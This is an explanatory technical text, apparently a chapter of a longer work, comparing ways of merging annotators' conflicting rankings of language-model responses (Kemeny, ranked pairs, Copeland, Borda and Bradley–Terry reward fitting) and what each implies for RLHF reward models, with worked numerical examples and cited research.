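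The result can also depend on how researchers turn people's answers into preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues studied surveys from four American presidential elections in which people rated three candidates from 0 to 100. In each survey, the majorities formed a consistent order. But in the 1980 survey, Carter beat Reagan if even small differences in a person's ratings counted as preferences, but lost to him if only differences of more than about 30 points counted. Researchers face the same choice with datasets like HelpSteer2, where they have to infer preferences from differences between scores.

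Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also report no cycles in *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, a benchmark for financial language models, though their rankings came from different test configurations instead of human annotators. They tested four models on 253 exchanges between Japanese companies and investors, and ranked the models in 45 ways by combining five sets of instructions, three settings for randomness and three measures of performance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat each of the other models in a majority of these rankings, and the majorities formed a complete order.

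This is weak evidence about human annotators. All 45 rankings used the same 253 questions, and each set of model answers produced three rankings, one for each measure. One model also won between 67% and 82% of its comparisons with the other three, so only those three could have formed a cycle.

Researchers should be able to count cycles among annotators directly with CoVal, the dataset built on OpenAI's survey, in which several people ranked the same four responses to each prompt. They could take the majority on each of the six pairs, set aside prompts with ties, and apply the formula for cycles of three. Some cycles would depend on a one-vote majority, so they would also need to check how many persist when they resample the participants.

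## How do Kemeny's, Borda's and related methods build one ranking?

When pairwise majorities form a cycle, every complete ranking contradicts at least one of them. Kemeny's method, ranked pairs and Borda's method still produce a complete ranking by using partial agreement between annotators' rankings, which is lost in a vote on complete rankings. For example, ABCD and ABDC order five of the six pairs the same way, so these methods count an annotator who submits ABCD as supporting ABDC on those five pairs.

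All three methods need only the number of annotators who prefer each response to each of the others. In the running example of 11 annotators (five ABC, four BCA and two CAB), 7 prefer A to B, 9 prefer B to C and 6 prefer C to A.

### Kemeny's method

John Kemeny's 1959 method chooses the ranking with the smallest total disagreement with the annotators' rankings. It measures disagreement by Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs of responses that two rankings order differently.

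1. Take a candidate ranking and find its distance from each annotator's ranking.
2. Add up these distances.
3. Do the same for all m! possible rankings and choose the one with the lowest total.

| Candidate | Distance from ABC (5 annotators) | Distance from BCA (4) | Distance from CAB (2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| BCA | 2 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| BAC | 1 | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| CAB | 2 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
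| ACB | 1 | 3 | 1 | 19 |
| CBA | 3 | 1 | 1 | 21 |

ABC has the lowest total, so it is the Kemeny ranking. BAC comes third even though nobody submitted it, ahead of CAB, which two annotators submitted.

The total of 12 is also the number of individual preferences that ABC overrules. Four annotators prefer B to A, two prefer C to B and six prefer C to A. ABC puts A above C even though most annotators prefer C to A.

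A Kemeny ranking can contradict a majority in this way only for responses that aren't next to each other. If a majority preferred the lower of two neighbours, swapping them would change only that pair's order and reduce the total distance, so the original ranking couldn't have had the lowest total. In the ranking ABC, majorities prefer A to B and B to C.

### The most likely ranking

There is a good argument for overruling the six annotators if the question has a right answer. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, illustrates it with Condorcet's example of 60 voters, who prefer A to B by 33 to 27, B to C by 42 to 18 and C to A by 35 to 25. The argument assumes that one ranking is correct and that each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability p, greater than 1/2, independently of all other judgments.

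If ABC is correct, the voters made 33 + 42 + 25 = 100 correct judgments and 80 wrong ones, and the probability of their votes is proportional to p^100 × (1 − p)^80. If BCA is correct, they made 104 correct judgments and 76 wrong ones, which makes their votes more probable because p is greater than 1 − p. The other four rankings give fewer than 100 correct judgments, so BCA is the most likely to be correct.

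The most likely ranking is always the Kemeny ranking, the one with the fewest wrong judgments. When three responses form a cycle, ignoring the narrowest majority gives this ranking. Here, that majority is the 33 to 27 for A over B. Young credits Condorcet with this rule for three options but says Condorcet failed to extend it correctly to more.

The same reasoning applies in the Mallows model, where the probability of a profile is proportional to φ raised to its total distance from the true ranking. The 11 annotators' rankings are a total distance of 12 from ABC and 14 from BCA. If all six rankings were equally plausible before anyone voted, ABC is φ^12/φ^14 = 1/φ² times as likely to be true as BCA, which is 9 times at φ = 1/3 and 2.8 times at φ = 0.6. The probability that ABC is the true ranking is then 87% at φ = 1/3 and 60% at φ = 0.6.

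The model also gives A a 90% probability of being better than C at φ = 1/3, and 75% at φ = 0.6, even though six of the 11 annotators prefer C. A majority of one is weak evidence, and the larger majorities for A over B and B over C both suggest that A is better than C.

This argument doesn't work for differences in taste. If six people prefer C to A, their opinions about B don't show that they are wrong. Kemeny's method can still be a reasonable compromise because it overrules as few individual preferences as possible, but overruling them doesn't correct any error. Young argues that treating disagreement as error and treating it as a conflict of values can lead to the same method. In *Optimal Voting Rules* (1995), he notes that one can also derive Kemeny's method from variations of the conditions in Arrow's theorem, a result about the limits of voting rules.

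When annotators differ in accuracy, Young's argument implies weighting each one in proportion to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the annotator judges a pair correctly. An annotator who is right 90% of the time then counts 5.4 times as much as one who is right 60% of the time. If the two CAB annotators were right 90% of the time and the other nine 60% of the time, the two would outweigh the nine by 10.8 to 9, and CAB would win. To set such weights, a developer needs each annotator's track record on questions with known answers.

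Caragiannis and colleagues prove that under the Mallows model, no rule needs fewer annotators than Kemeny's method, with ties broken at random, to find the true ranking with a given probability. Kemeny's method is equally accurate whichever ranking is true, and no rule has a higher accuracy averaged over all possible true rankings, so a rule that did better for some would do worse for others. They also construct a different noise model in which choosing the most likely ranking, as Kemeny's method does under the Mallows model, doesn't make the best use of the votes.

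These results assume that every annotator follows the model. Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, warn that a single outlying vote can badly distort the most likely ranking. They propose a method that tolerates almost 10% of the rankings being arbitrary or coordinated. Their guarantee requires a number of rankings that grows roughly with (m/ε)², where m is the number of responses and ε is the corrupted share. For four responses and a share of 5%, that expression is 6,400, far more rankings than a normal annotation panel provides. They also note that ordinary pairwise majorities withstand a small share of corrupted rankings when honest annotators are accurate enough.

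### Computing the Kemeny ranking

Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, a result that Caragiannis and colleagues credit to a 1989 paper by Bartholdi and colleagues. This means no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

This hardly matters for the lists annotators usually rank. A computer can quickly check all 362,880 rankings of nine responses. Twenty responses have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible rankings, too many to check one by one.

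Long lists can be ranked without checking every possible ranking. Young expresses the problem as an integer program, a standard form that optimisation software can handle. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* notes that fast methods can also get as close to the lowest total as the user wants. Liu and Moitra add that if the rankings come from a Mallows model, efficient algorithms find the most likely ranking with high probability. The hard cases are therefore long lists on which the annotators' disagreements don't fit a Mallows model.

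### Ranked pairs

Ranked pairs, also known as Tideman's method, gives priority to the largest majorities. It accepts the verdicts on pairs one at a time, from the largest majority to the smallest, and skips any verdict that would complete a cycle with those it has already accepted. For the 11 annotators:

1. Accept B over C (9 to 2).
2. Accept A over B (7 to 4).
3. Skip C over A (6 to 5), because A is already above B and B above C.

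The result is ABC, the same as the Kemeny ranking. With three responses and no ties, the two methods always agree, because both discard the narrowest majority in a cycle.

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset of 161,443 chatbot messages, which more than 13,500 volunteers helped create. Volunteers ranked alternative replies to the same message. The researchers considered any one person's ranking too unreliable because human preferences vary so much, so they used a variant of ranked pairs to merge several rankings into a "consensus opinion" that developers could use to train reward models.

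One related method counts, for each pair of replies, how many people preferred one to the other. It then adds these preferences to a diagram as arrows pointing from the preferred reply to the other, starting with the most common and leaving out any arrow that would complete a circle. To produce the final ranking, it repeatedly removes a reply that no remaining arrow points to and places it next in the list.

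Kilcher and colleagues published settings that require three rankings and allow at most two replies to a message, although the settings changed during the project. With two replies, ranked pairs gives the same result as a simple majority vote. With more replies but only three annotators, every pairwise verdict is either unanimous or 2 to 1. Unanimous verdicts alone can't form a cycle, and 2 to 1 verdicts are all equally strong, so the way ranked pairs resolves a cycle depends on its tie-breaking rule. The method needs more annotators for the sizes of the majorities to be informative.

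A more recent system, *LA-MARRVEL* (2025), uses a language model to prioritise genes that might explain a patient's rare disease. It applies ranked pairs to partial rankings and treats any gene that a ranking leaves out as worse than every gene it includes. That may suit a search for the most promising genes, but it would be a mistake with annotators who hadn't seen some of the responses.

### Copeland's method

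Copeland's method, which *SP-Rank* (2026) credits to a 1951 paper by Arthur Copeland, ranks responses by how many others they beat in pairwise comparisons. In the running example, A beats only B, B beats only C and C beats only A. Each has one win, so all three tie.

If no pair is tied, Copeland's method gives a complete order only when the pairwise majorities already do. A complete order requires all m responses to have different numbers of wins, which must then be m − 1, m − 2 and so on down to 0. The first response therefore beats all the others, the second beats all but the first, and so on, so the majorities contain no cycle.

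Copeland's method can still separate a clear winner from a cycle below it. In Miller's profile, where D beats A, B and C and those three form a cycle, D has three wins and each of the others has one. However, the method ignores the size of each majority, so in the running profile B's 9 to 2 win over C counts the same as C's 6 to 5 win over A.

### Borda's method

The French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda presented his method to the Academy of Sciences in 1770. With m responses, each annotator's first choice receives m − 1 points, the second m − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. The final ranking orders the responses by total points, from highest to lowest.

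| Response | From 5 ABC annotators | From 4 BCA annotators | From 2 CAB annotators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 0 | 13 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The Borda ranking is BAC, so B comes first although 7 of the 11 annotators prefer A to B.

In Borda's method, each annotator gives a response one point for every response ranked below it. As Young notes, a response's Borda total is therefore the number of pairwise votes it wins against all its rivals combined. B wins 4 votes against A and 9 against C, for a total of 13. A wins 7 against B and 5 against C, for a total of 12.

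Unlike a pairwise majority, Borda's method takes into account how far apart A and B are in each ranking. Seven annotators put A one place above B, and four put B two places above A. A majority vote favors A by 7 to 4, while Borda's method favors B by 8 to 7. Weighting votes by distance makes sense if a larger gap reflects a stronger preference.

In the earlier example of a grieving user, reply B mixes religious and secular comfort. Borda's method is attractive for this kind of compromise, but a ranking doesn't show how strongly annotators feel about their preferences. The seven who prefer A, the religious reply, might care a great deal about losing it, while the four who prefer B might see little difference among the replies.

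Borda originally objected to counting only first places. Young illustrates the problem with 21 voters, of whom seven submit BCA, seven ACB, six CBA and one ABC. A has the most first places (8) and C the fewest (6). But C is second for 14 voters and last for only one, and the Borda totals are 26 for C, 21 for B and 16 for A, which reverses the order by first places. Majority voting on pairs also gives CBA in this example.

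A statistical argument also favors Borda's method when the aim is to find the single best response. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, notes that an option that beats every other in pairwise votes isn't always the most likely to be the best, and that Borda's method sometimes gives a better estimate.

The running profile shows how this can happen. The probability that A is best is the sum of the probabilities of the two rankings that put A first, ABC and ACB, whose total distances are 12 and 19. For B, the two rankings are BCA and BAC, with distances of 14 and 15. In the Mallows model, A is more likely to be best if φ^12 + φ^19 is larger than φ^14 + φ^15, which is true when φ is below about 0.84. Above that, ABC is still the most likely complete ranking, but B is more likely to be best, because its two fairly good rankings are together more probable than A's one good and one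 poor ranking.

At φ = 0.84, annotators order neighbouring responses correctly only about 54% of the time. This argument for Borda's method therefore applies here only if annotators are barely better than chance, which may be realistic when responses are very close in quality.

### Responses that change the result for others

Condorcet strongly objected to Borda's method. Young describes Condorcet's example, in which 81 voters rank Peter, Paul and Jack. Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and also beats Jack, but Paul has 109 Borda points and Peter has 101. Paul leads on points because 69 voters rank him above Jack, while only 60 rank Peter above Jack. Condorcet considered these comparisons with Jack irrelevant to whether Peter or Paul is better.

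The objection is stronger when voters are expressing tastes than when they are judging facts. If there is a correct order, how often voters rank each candidate above Jack is some evidence of how good that candidate is, and a majority of 41 to 40 is weak evidence by comparison. If the voters want different things, it is hard to see why Jack's presence should make Paul win when a majority prefers another candidate to him.

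The same thing happens in the running profile, where A would beat B by 7 to 4 under every method if C weren't on the list. *Aggregation* gives a weaker condition that Borda's method does meet. If every annotator keeps A and B in the same order, with the same number of responses between them, changes elsewhere in the rankings can't switch the winner between A and B.

This dependence matters for language models because developers choose which responses annotators see, and a model may produce several that are nearly identical. Suppose the list also includes D, a slightly worse version of C that every annotator ranks directly below C. The Borda totals become 22 for B, 19 for C, 17 for A and 8 for D. Adding D has moved C ahead of A, although no annotator has changed their ranking of A, B and C.

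This can happen with Kemeny's method too. It ranks A above C in the running profile, but without B, C would beat A by 6 to 5. Adding D leaves the first three responses in the same order but reduces the gap between the best ranking and the runner-up from 2 to 1. The totals are 20 for ABCD and 21 for BCDA. With three near-copies of C instead of one, A would fall from first place to last.

### How much the choice of method matters

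If the pairwise majorities form a complete order, Kemeny's method, ranked pairs and Copeland's method all return it, but Borda's method may not. When the majorities form a cycle among four or more responses, the four methods can each produce a different result. For example, suppose 13 annotators rank four responses, with five submitting ABCD, four BCDA and four CDAB.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
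| Ranked pairs | ABCD |
| Kemeny | BCDA |
| Borda | CBAD |
| Copeland | B and C tied, then A and D tied |

A beats B by 9 to 4 but loses to both C and D by 8 to 5. Ranked pairs accepts the larger majorities first, which are A's over B and B's 9 to 4 wins over C and D, so it has to skip the two 8 to 5 majorities against A. Kemeny's method instead overrules the 9 to 4 majority for A over B, because this gives a total distance of 27, compared with 28 for the ranked pairs result. Although the totals differ by only 1, A is first under ranked pairs and last under Kemeny's method. Borda's method puts C first because four annotators rank it first and nobody ranks it last.

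The profile is deliberately extreme, and the methods seem to perform more similarly in practice. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six language models answer questions and rank all six answers to each, including their own. The researchers merged each set of rankings with eight methods and compared the results with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes on pairs of responses.

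On one of their benchmarks, Kemeny's method had the highest average correlation with the leaderboard by one measure (0.37, compared with 0.34 for Copeland's method and 0.30 for Borda's). By another measure, Dodgson's method, which is also based on pairwise majorities, came first (0.37, compared with 0.36 for Kemeny's, 0.35 for Borda's and 0.32 for Copeland's). These differences are small compared with the variation between questions (a standard deviation of about 0.5 on the first measure and 0.35 on the second).

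Gao and colleagues conclude that Kemeny's method matches human preferences best overall and use it as their default. Their comparison is only a rough test, because a leaderboard that ranks models over many prompts isn't a correct ranking of six answers to one question. The best answer to that question may well come from a low-ranked model.

### Choosing a method by its consistency

Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, suggest choosing the method whose rankings differ least between random groups of annotators. They split the annotators at random into two groups, apply each candidate method to both and measure the Kendall tau distance between the two rankings. A pair of responses tied in either ranking adds half a point to the distance. After many random splits, they select the method with the lowest average distance.

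Suppose one such split of the 11 annotators puts three who ranked the responses ABC, one who ranked them BCA and one who ranked them CAB in the first group. The second group then has two ABC rankings, three BCA and one CAB. Kemeny's method gives ABC for the first group and BCA for the second, and the distance between these rankings is 2. Borda's method gives ABC for the first group and puts B ahead of a tie between A and C for the second, a distance of 1.5. Borda's method is more consistent on this split, but the choice between the methods depends on the average distance over many splits.

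Berker and colleagues tested the procedure in simulations with 100 annotators and 100 items. The method that was most consistent across splits also came closest to the true ranking. This was Kemeny's method when the rankings came from a Mallows model. When they came from a Plackett–Luce model, which gives each item a weight, it was the method that fits that model.

Results on real data were less uniform. The researchers studied reviews of more than 1,600 proposals for time on the ALMA radio telescope, where each reviewer ranked ten proposals. Borda's method was about as consistent as the best methods they tried, while Kemeny's was clearly worse. But with so many proposals, they couldn't compute the true Kemeny ranking and used the best one found after 15 minutes. Kemeny's poor result may therefore be due more to the difficulty of computing the ranking than to the method itself.

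In 21 of 25 American local elections, at least one method gave exactly the same ranking for both halves of the voters in every split tested, but the method varied between elections. These elections had thousands of voters. With 11 annotators, each half contains only five or six people on average, so the comparison is much noisier.

Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since both halves of a panel can share the same mistake. The most obvious way to game consistency is to always return the same ranking. Berker and colleagues rule this out by considering only methods that treat all responses and all annotators alike.

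Choosing the method based on the data can also lower a response's place in the final ranking when an annotator moves it up, because that change can lead the procedure to select a different method. Berker and colleagues prove that this can happen under any selection procedure that treats the top and bottom of the rankings symmetrically, although they rarely saw it in their experiments. A fixed selection procedure still prevents developers from trying several methods and keeping the one whose result they prefer.

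### What to publish with a merged ranking

A merged ranking doesn't show how much the annotators disagreed. The Kemeny ranking in the running example is ABC, and it would also be ABC if all 11 annotators had submitted that order. Anyone who publishes a merged ranking should therefore include the count for each pair, which takes little space for a short list. In the example, the counts would show that a majority of 6 to 5 preferred C to A, although the merged ranking puts A above C.

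The total distance is also useful, especially when compared with the lowest total that the pairwise counts would allow. If each pair could be decided separately by majority, 4 + 2 + 5 = 11 preferences would be overruled. ABC has a total distance of 12, so making the ranking consistent means overruling one more preference. This difference is zero when the majorities don't form a cycle, and it grows with the size of the majorities the ranking has to contradict.

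The totals of the runners-up show whether the result is nearly a tie. BCA's total is only 2 higher than ABC's, and a single annotator could reverse their order. If one of the five ABC annotators had submitted BCA, BCA's total would be 12 and ABC's 14, and A would drop from first place to last. If instead one of the four BCA annotators had submitted BAC, the cycle would disappear and the majorities would form the order ABC. Recomputing the ranking with each annotator left out in turn, or with random resamples of the panel, would reveal this kind of instability.

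A developer can easily lose this information when training a reward model. Splitting the ranking ABC into pairs produces three training examples: A is better than B, B is better than C, and A is better than C. Without the counts, the last example looks as certain as the other two, although more annotators disagreed with it than agreed.

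## What happens when conflicting rankings are fitted with one score per response?

Developers who train language models often split each annotator's ranking into pairs without first merging the rankings. They then look for the set of scores, one per response, that best fits all the pairs. Sorting the responses by score produces a ranking, so the fitting is itself a form of rank aggregation. The resulting ranking can contradict majority preferences even when those preferences don't form a cycle.

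### From rankings to scores

The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability that an annotator prefers A to B at

σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so one score can be fixed at zero.

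In the running example, five annotators submit ABC, four BCA and two CAB. Splitting these 11 rankings gives 33 comparisons. If we treat them as independent, the probability of observing all of them, called the likelihood, is

σ(r_A − r_B)^7 × σ(r_B − r_A)^4 × σ(r_B − r_C)^9 × σ(r_C − r_B)^2 × σ(r_C − r_A)^6 × σ(r_A − r_C)^5.

Fitting means finding the scores that make this product as large as possible. In practice, developers minimise the negative of its logarithm, which they call the loss.

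No scores can match all the counts in this profile. Under the model, the odds that A beats C equal the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C. The votes give odds of 7 to 4 and 9 to 2, so A should beat C by almost 8 to 1, but A loses to C by 6 to 5.

With C's score fixed at 0, the best fit gives A a score of about 0.50 and B about 0.62. The fitted order is therefore B, A, C, although 7 of the 11 annotators prefer A to B.

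| Verdict | Actual votes | Votes predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 7 of 11 | 5.2 |
| B over C | 9 of 11 | 7.2 |
| C over A | 6 of 11 | 4.2 |

The scores predict about 1.8 votes too few for each of the three verdicts. The errors are equal because the best fit always predicts each response's total wins correctly. If it predicts too few wins for A against B, it must predict too many for A against C by the same amount, and so on around the cycle. The scores therefore don't reflect the cycle.

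### The fitted order follows total wins

B comes first because it has 13 wins, compared with 12 for A and 8 for C. The response with the most wins comes first in any profile where every pair has the same number of votes, n.

At the best fit, the derivative of the likelihood with respect to each score is zero, which requires each response's predicted wins to equal its actual wins. The predicted wins of a response with score t are the sum of n × σ(t − r_z) over every other response z. Adding n/2 for an imaginary tie with itself extends the sum to all the responses, so it is the same function of t for each of them. This function increases with t, so a response with more wins must have a higher score.

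Total wins are the same as Borda points, so the fitted order is the Borda ranking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this for language model training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the equation behind the result goes back to Zermelo and that Anderson and colleagues had already stated it in nearly the modern form.

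Siththaranjan and colleagues apply the result to what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most feedback would favour other content over information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training would make the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority would benefit slightly, but poorer students would lose advice they depend on.

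Annotators also have an incentive to misreport their preferences. In the running example, two of the five ABC annotators could submit ACB instead, pretending B is their last choice. A would then have 12 wins, B 11 and C 10, so A would replace B in first place.

The scores affect what the language model writes. In the standard theory that Halpern and colleagues set out, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β controls how strongly the scores count, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If β is 10, B's lead of 0.12 over A multiplies B's probability relative to A's by about 3.5.

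Some developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but this doesn't avoid the problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with enough data, DPO raises the probability of the responses with the highest Borda scores the most.

### Why the choice of responses matters

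The equivalence assumes that every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared. If some responses appear more often, the fitted order follows a weighted Borda score, which is the chance that a response beats an alternative drawn from those shown to annotators.

Suppose developers draw both responses in each comparison at random, with A and B equally likely to appear. A's direct comparison with B, which it wins by 7 votes to 4, raises its score relative to B's. Comparisons with C lower it, because B gets 9 votes against C and A gets 5. The order of A and B therefore depends on how often C is drawn, even if every annotator's ranking stays the same. A scores higher if C makes up less than 3/11 of the draws, or about 27%, and B scores higher if C's share is larger.

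In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a much smaller change reverses the order of two responses. Half of the users strongly prefer response 1 to response 2, and the other half strongly prefer the reverse. Increasing a third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% moves response 1 ahead of response 2. More data wouldn't help, since the result already assumes unlimited comparisons. But the example starts from a near-tie, with response 2 winning the direct comparison only 50.2% of the time, so most orders would be harder to reverse.

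They found the same sensitivity in preferences estimated from a Pew Research Center survey, in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When all five possible answers were sampled equally, "not too likely" had the highest Borda score, although each political group ranked it second or third. A moderate change in how often each answer was sampled put a different answer first.

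Near-copies cause the same problem. For example, adding a slightly worse version of C moved C ahead of A in the Borda ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, which gives less weight to responses that have close neighbours. Each response's weight is the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other candidate, so near-copies split one weight between them. If C and its copy together had the same weight as A alone and B alone, C would stay behind A. The method still requires someone to choose a measure of how similar two responses are.

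### When scores can reproduce every majority

Liu and colleagues show that, if no pair of responses is tied, scores that match every majority exist if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. To match a majority, the response it prefers only has to have the higher score, by any amount. When there is a cycle, replacing the Bradley–Terry formula with another one therefore can't produce scores that match every majority.

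If each response gets one score, no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The same is true of longer cycles.

For the other direction, suppose there is no cycle. Then there is a Condorcet winner, as shown earlier. We give that response the highest score and set it aside. The remaining responses have no cycle either, so one of them beats the rest and gets the next-highest score. Repeating this gives the responses scores that agree with every majority.

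No formula can assign one score per response that reproduces every majority preference if those preferences form a cycle. Without a cycle, such scores exist, but Bradley–Terry fitting may not produce them.

The earlier panel of nine annotators, five ranking the responses ABC and four BCA, shows this. Its majorities form the order ABC, which scores of 2, 1 and 0 would reproduce. But B wins 13 pairwise comparisons, A wins 10 and C wins 4, so the fitted order is BAC. B's unanimous win over C counts for more than A's 5 to 4 majority over B.

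If annotators choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, majority votes and total wins rank the responses in the same order, given enough data. A response with a higher true score wins the majority against any response with a lower one, and it also has more total wins. The two orders can differ when annotators belong to groups with different tastes, because a mixture of groups generally doesn't follow the model even if each group does.

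### Scores computed from features

So far, each response could have any score. A real reward model must also score responses nobody has ranked, so it computes the score from features of the text. The scores can then no longer be set independently, and fitting can fail even when all the annotators agree.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, where the score is a weighted sum of a response's features. It tests whether the fitted scores meet two requirements. Unanimity means that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response must score higher. Pairwise majority consistency means that if the majority preferences between pairs of responses form a complete order, and some choice of weights can produce that order, the fitted scores must produce it too.

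They prove that standard fitting can violate both, even if every annotator ranks every response. The theorem covers a wide class of convex loss functions, including Bradley–Terry's. Their construction uses six responses with two features each, and works as follows when two thirds of the annotators are in the larger group:

1. Place three responses at P = (2, 1), Q = (1, 1) and R = (0, 0). The larger group ranks them PQR and the smaller group RQP. The best-fitting weights are about 0.47 for the first feature and 0 for the second.
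2. Add a near-copy of each response, P′, Q′ and R′, with the first feature lowered by 0.01. Raise the second feature of R′ by 0.005.
3. Let the larger group submit PP′QQ′R′R and the smaller group R′RQ′QP′P. The groups disagree about most pairs, but everyone prefers R′ to R.
4. Fit the weights again. They hardly change, to about 0.46 and 0.01, so R′ scores about 0.005 less than R.

The fitted scores contradict both a unanimous preference and a complete ranking that two thirds of the annotators submitted. A weighted sum with weights of 1 and 4 would have produced that ranking, so the failure comes from the fitting. The published proof instead assigns weights of 1 and 1 to the larger group, which would put R above R′. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the proof contains an incorrect value and that the theorem still holds after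 the correction.

This happens because R and R′ are almost identical. Putting them in the wrong order adds very little to the loss, while the comparisons among P, Q and R involve large feature differences and largely determine the weights. If each response could have its own score, the scores would always match unanimous preferences, because a response that everyone prefers to another has more total wins.

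The construction proves that the failure is possible, but not that it does much harm, because a score difference of 0.005 between two near-copies would barely affect a chatbot. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. The weighted sum is also a simplification, since developers usually train the features along with the weights.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that unanimity can still fail with more flexible models, both when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree and when a small neural network with one hidden layer computes it from the features. They could restore unanimity for weighted sums by spreading the comparisons evenly over all directions in the feature space and keeping the compared responses an equal distance apart, but pairwise majority consistency could fail even with such data.

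Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, which they call leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality (another name for unanimity). It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it picks the response that wins the most pairwise majorities, choosing only from responses that some set of weights could put there without changing the places already filled or contradicting a unanimous preference. A computer can do this quickly, using only the majority winner of each pair and the unanimous verdicts.

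In the six-response example, the rule returns the larger group's ranking. It satisfies both requirements, but it assumes that some choice of weights can reproduce each annotator's ranking. Like Copeland's method, it also leaves A, B and C tied in the running example, so their order depends on how it breaks ties.

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption about annotators' rankings. They add a small correction to each response's weighted sum to get its score, and minimise the total correction while preserving the unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as possible. The corrections can't be applied to new responses, so a second version also penalises errors in the ranking the weighted sum gives on its own. On one real dataset, this version's weighted sum violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than Bradley–Terry fitting.

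### One label for each pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, attribute the success of training on human feedback, despite the fitting's failure to meet such basic requirements, to the fact that developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. If exactly one annotator judges each pair, and each response can have any score, Bradley–Terry fitting reproduces the majorities' order if they form one and puts a Condorcet winner first if there is one.

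This is because each pair now contributes exactly one win, so a response's total wins equal the number of contests it wins, as in Copeland's method. A Condorcet winner wins all its contests and comes first. In the nine-annotator panel, B gained its lead by winning one contest by a large margin, and no margin can be large when every contest has only one vote.

However, a "majority" in this theorem is one person's judgment. If each pair is judged by one annotator drawn independently at random from the running example, the labels match the panel's three majorities only 28% of the time. They form the order ABC 24% of the time and BCA 16% of the time. The fitted scores will follow whichever labels were collected, even though those labels may not represent the panel.

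The theorem also treats each prompt separately. A real reward model learns from thousands of prompts at once, with no record of which annotator judged which pair. If different people label similar prompts, the model has to combine their verdicts, which again produces something like the Borda result. The theorem therefore only partly explains why training on human feedback succeeds. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour largely incidental, a result of saving money on labels.

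One proposal for prompts with several annotators is to replace all the votes on a pair with one label, the majority's choice, before fitting. The loss then has a single term for each pair, −log σ(r_winner − r_loser). The fitted order is again the Copeland ranking, and the method satisfies both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency.

Ge and colleagues had studied the same change for weighted sums, where it also restored pairwise majority consistency but not unanimity. They prove that if the scores must be weighted sums, no rule based only on the majority verdicts can guarantee unanimity. The two papers make different assumptions about the scores and the votes, so they don't contradict each other.

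| Result | Allowed scores | Votes on each pair | Fitted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | Any score for each response | All votes, pairs compared equally often | Borda ranking, which can break majorities |
| Ge and colleagues, standard fitting | Weighted sum of features | All votes | Can break majorities and unanimity |
| Ge and colleagues, majority labels | Weighted sum of features | One majority label | Keeps majorities if a weighted sum can, but can break unanimity |
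| Xiao and colleagues, standard fitting | Any score for each response | Exactly one annotator's label | Agrees with the labels if they form an order |
| Xiao and colleagues, majority labels | Any score for each response | One majority label | Copeland ranking, which keeps majorities and unanimity |

In the nine-annotator panel, majority labels change the fitted order from BAC to ABC, the order the majorities support. In the running example, majority labels give A, B and C equal scores. Equal scores at least don't hide the cycle, but they give a developer no order to use.

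### What a majority label leaves out

Reducing each pair of responses to a majority label treats a 6 to 5 split the same as an 11 to 0 vote. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers do this deliberately because they regard the disagreement as noise.

With only two responses, fitting the individual votes makes the score difference equal to the log of the vote ratio. A 6 to 5 majority gives a difference of log(6/5), or about 0.18, and a 10 to 1 majority gives log(10), or about 2.3. A unanimous vote has no best fit, because increasing the difference always makes the votes more likely. Developers prevent runaway scores by penalizing large ones or by stopping training early. Fitting only the majority label pushes the scores apart without limit even for a 6 to 5 split, because the label discards the minority votes.

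One annotator can then change the scores a lot. Suppose one of the two CAB annotators in the running example submits ACB instead. The 6 to 5 majority for C over A becomes 6 to 5 for A over C. With majority labels, the scores were equal but now rank A first, B second and C third, and the differences between them would grow without limit if there were no penalty. When all the votes are kept, the scores of A, B and C change from 0.50, 0.62 and 0 to 0.76, 0.76 and 0, so A and B tie.

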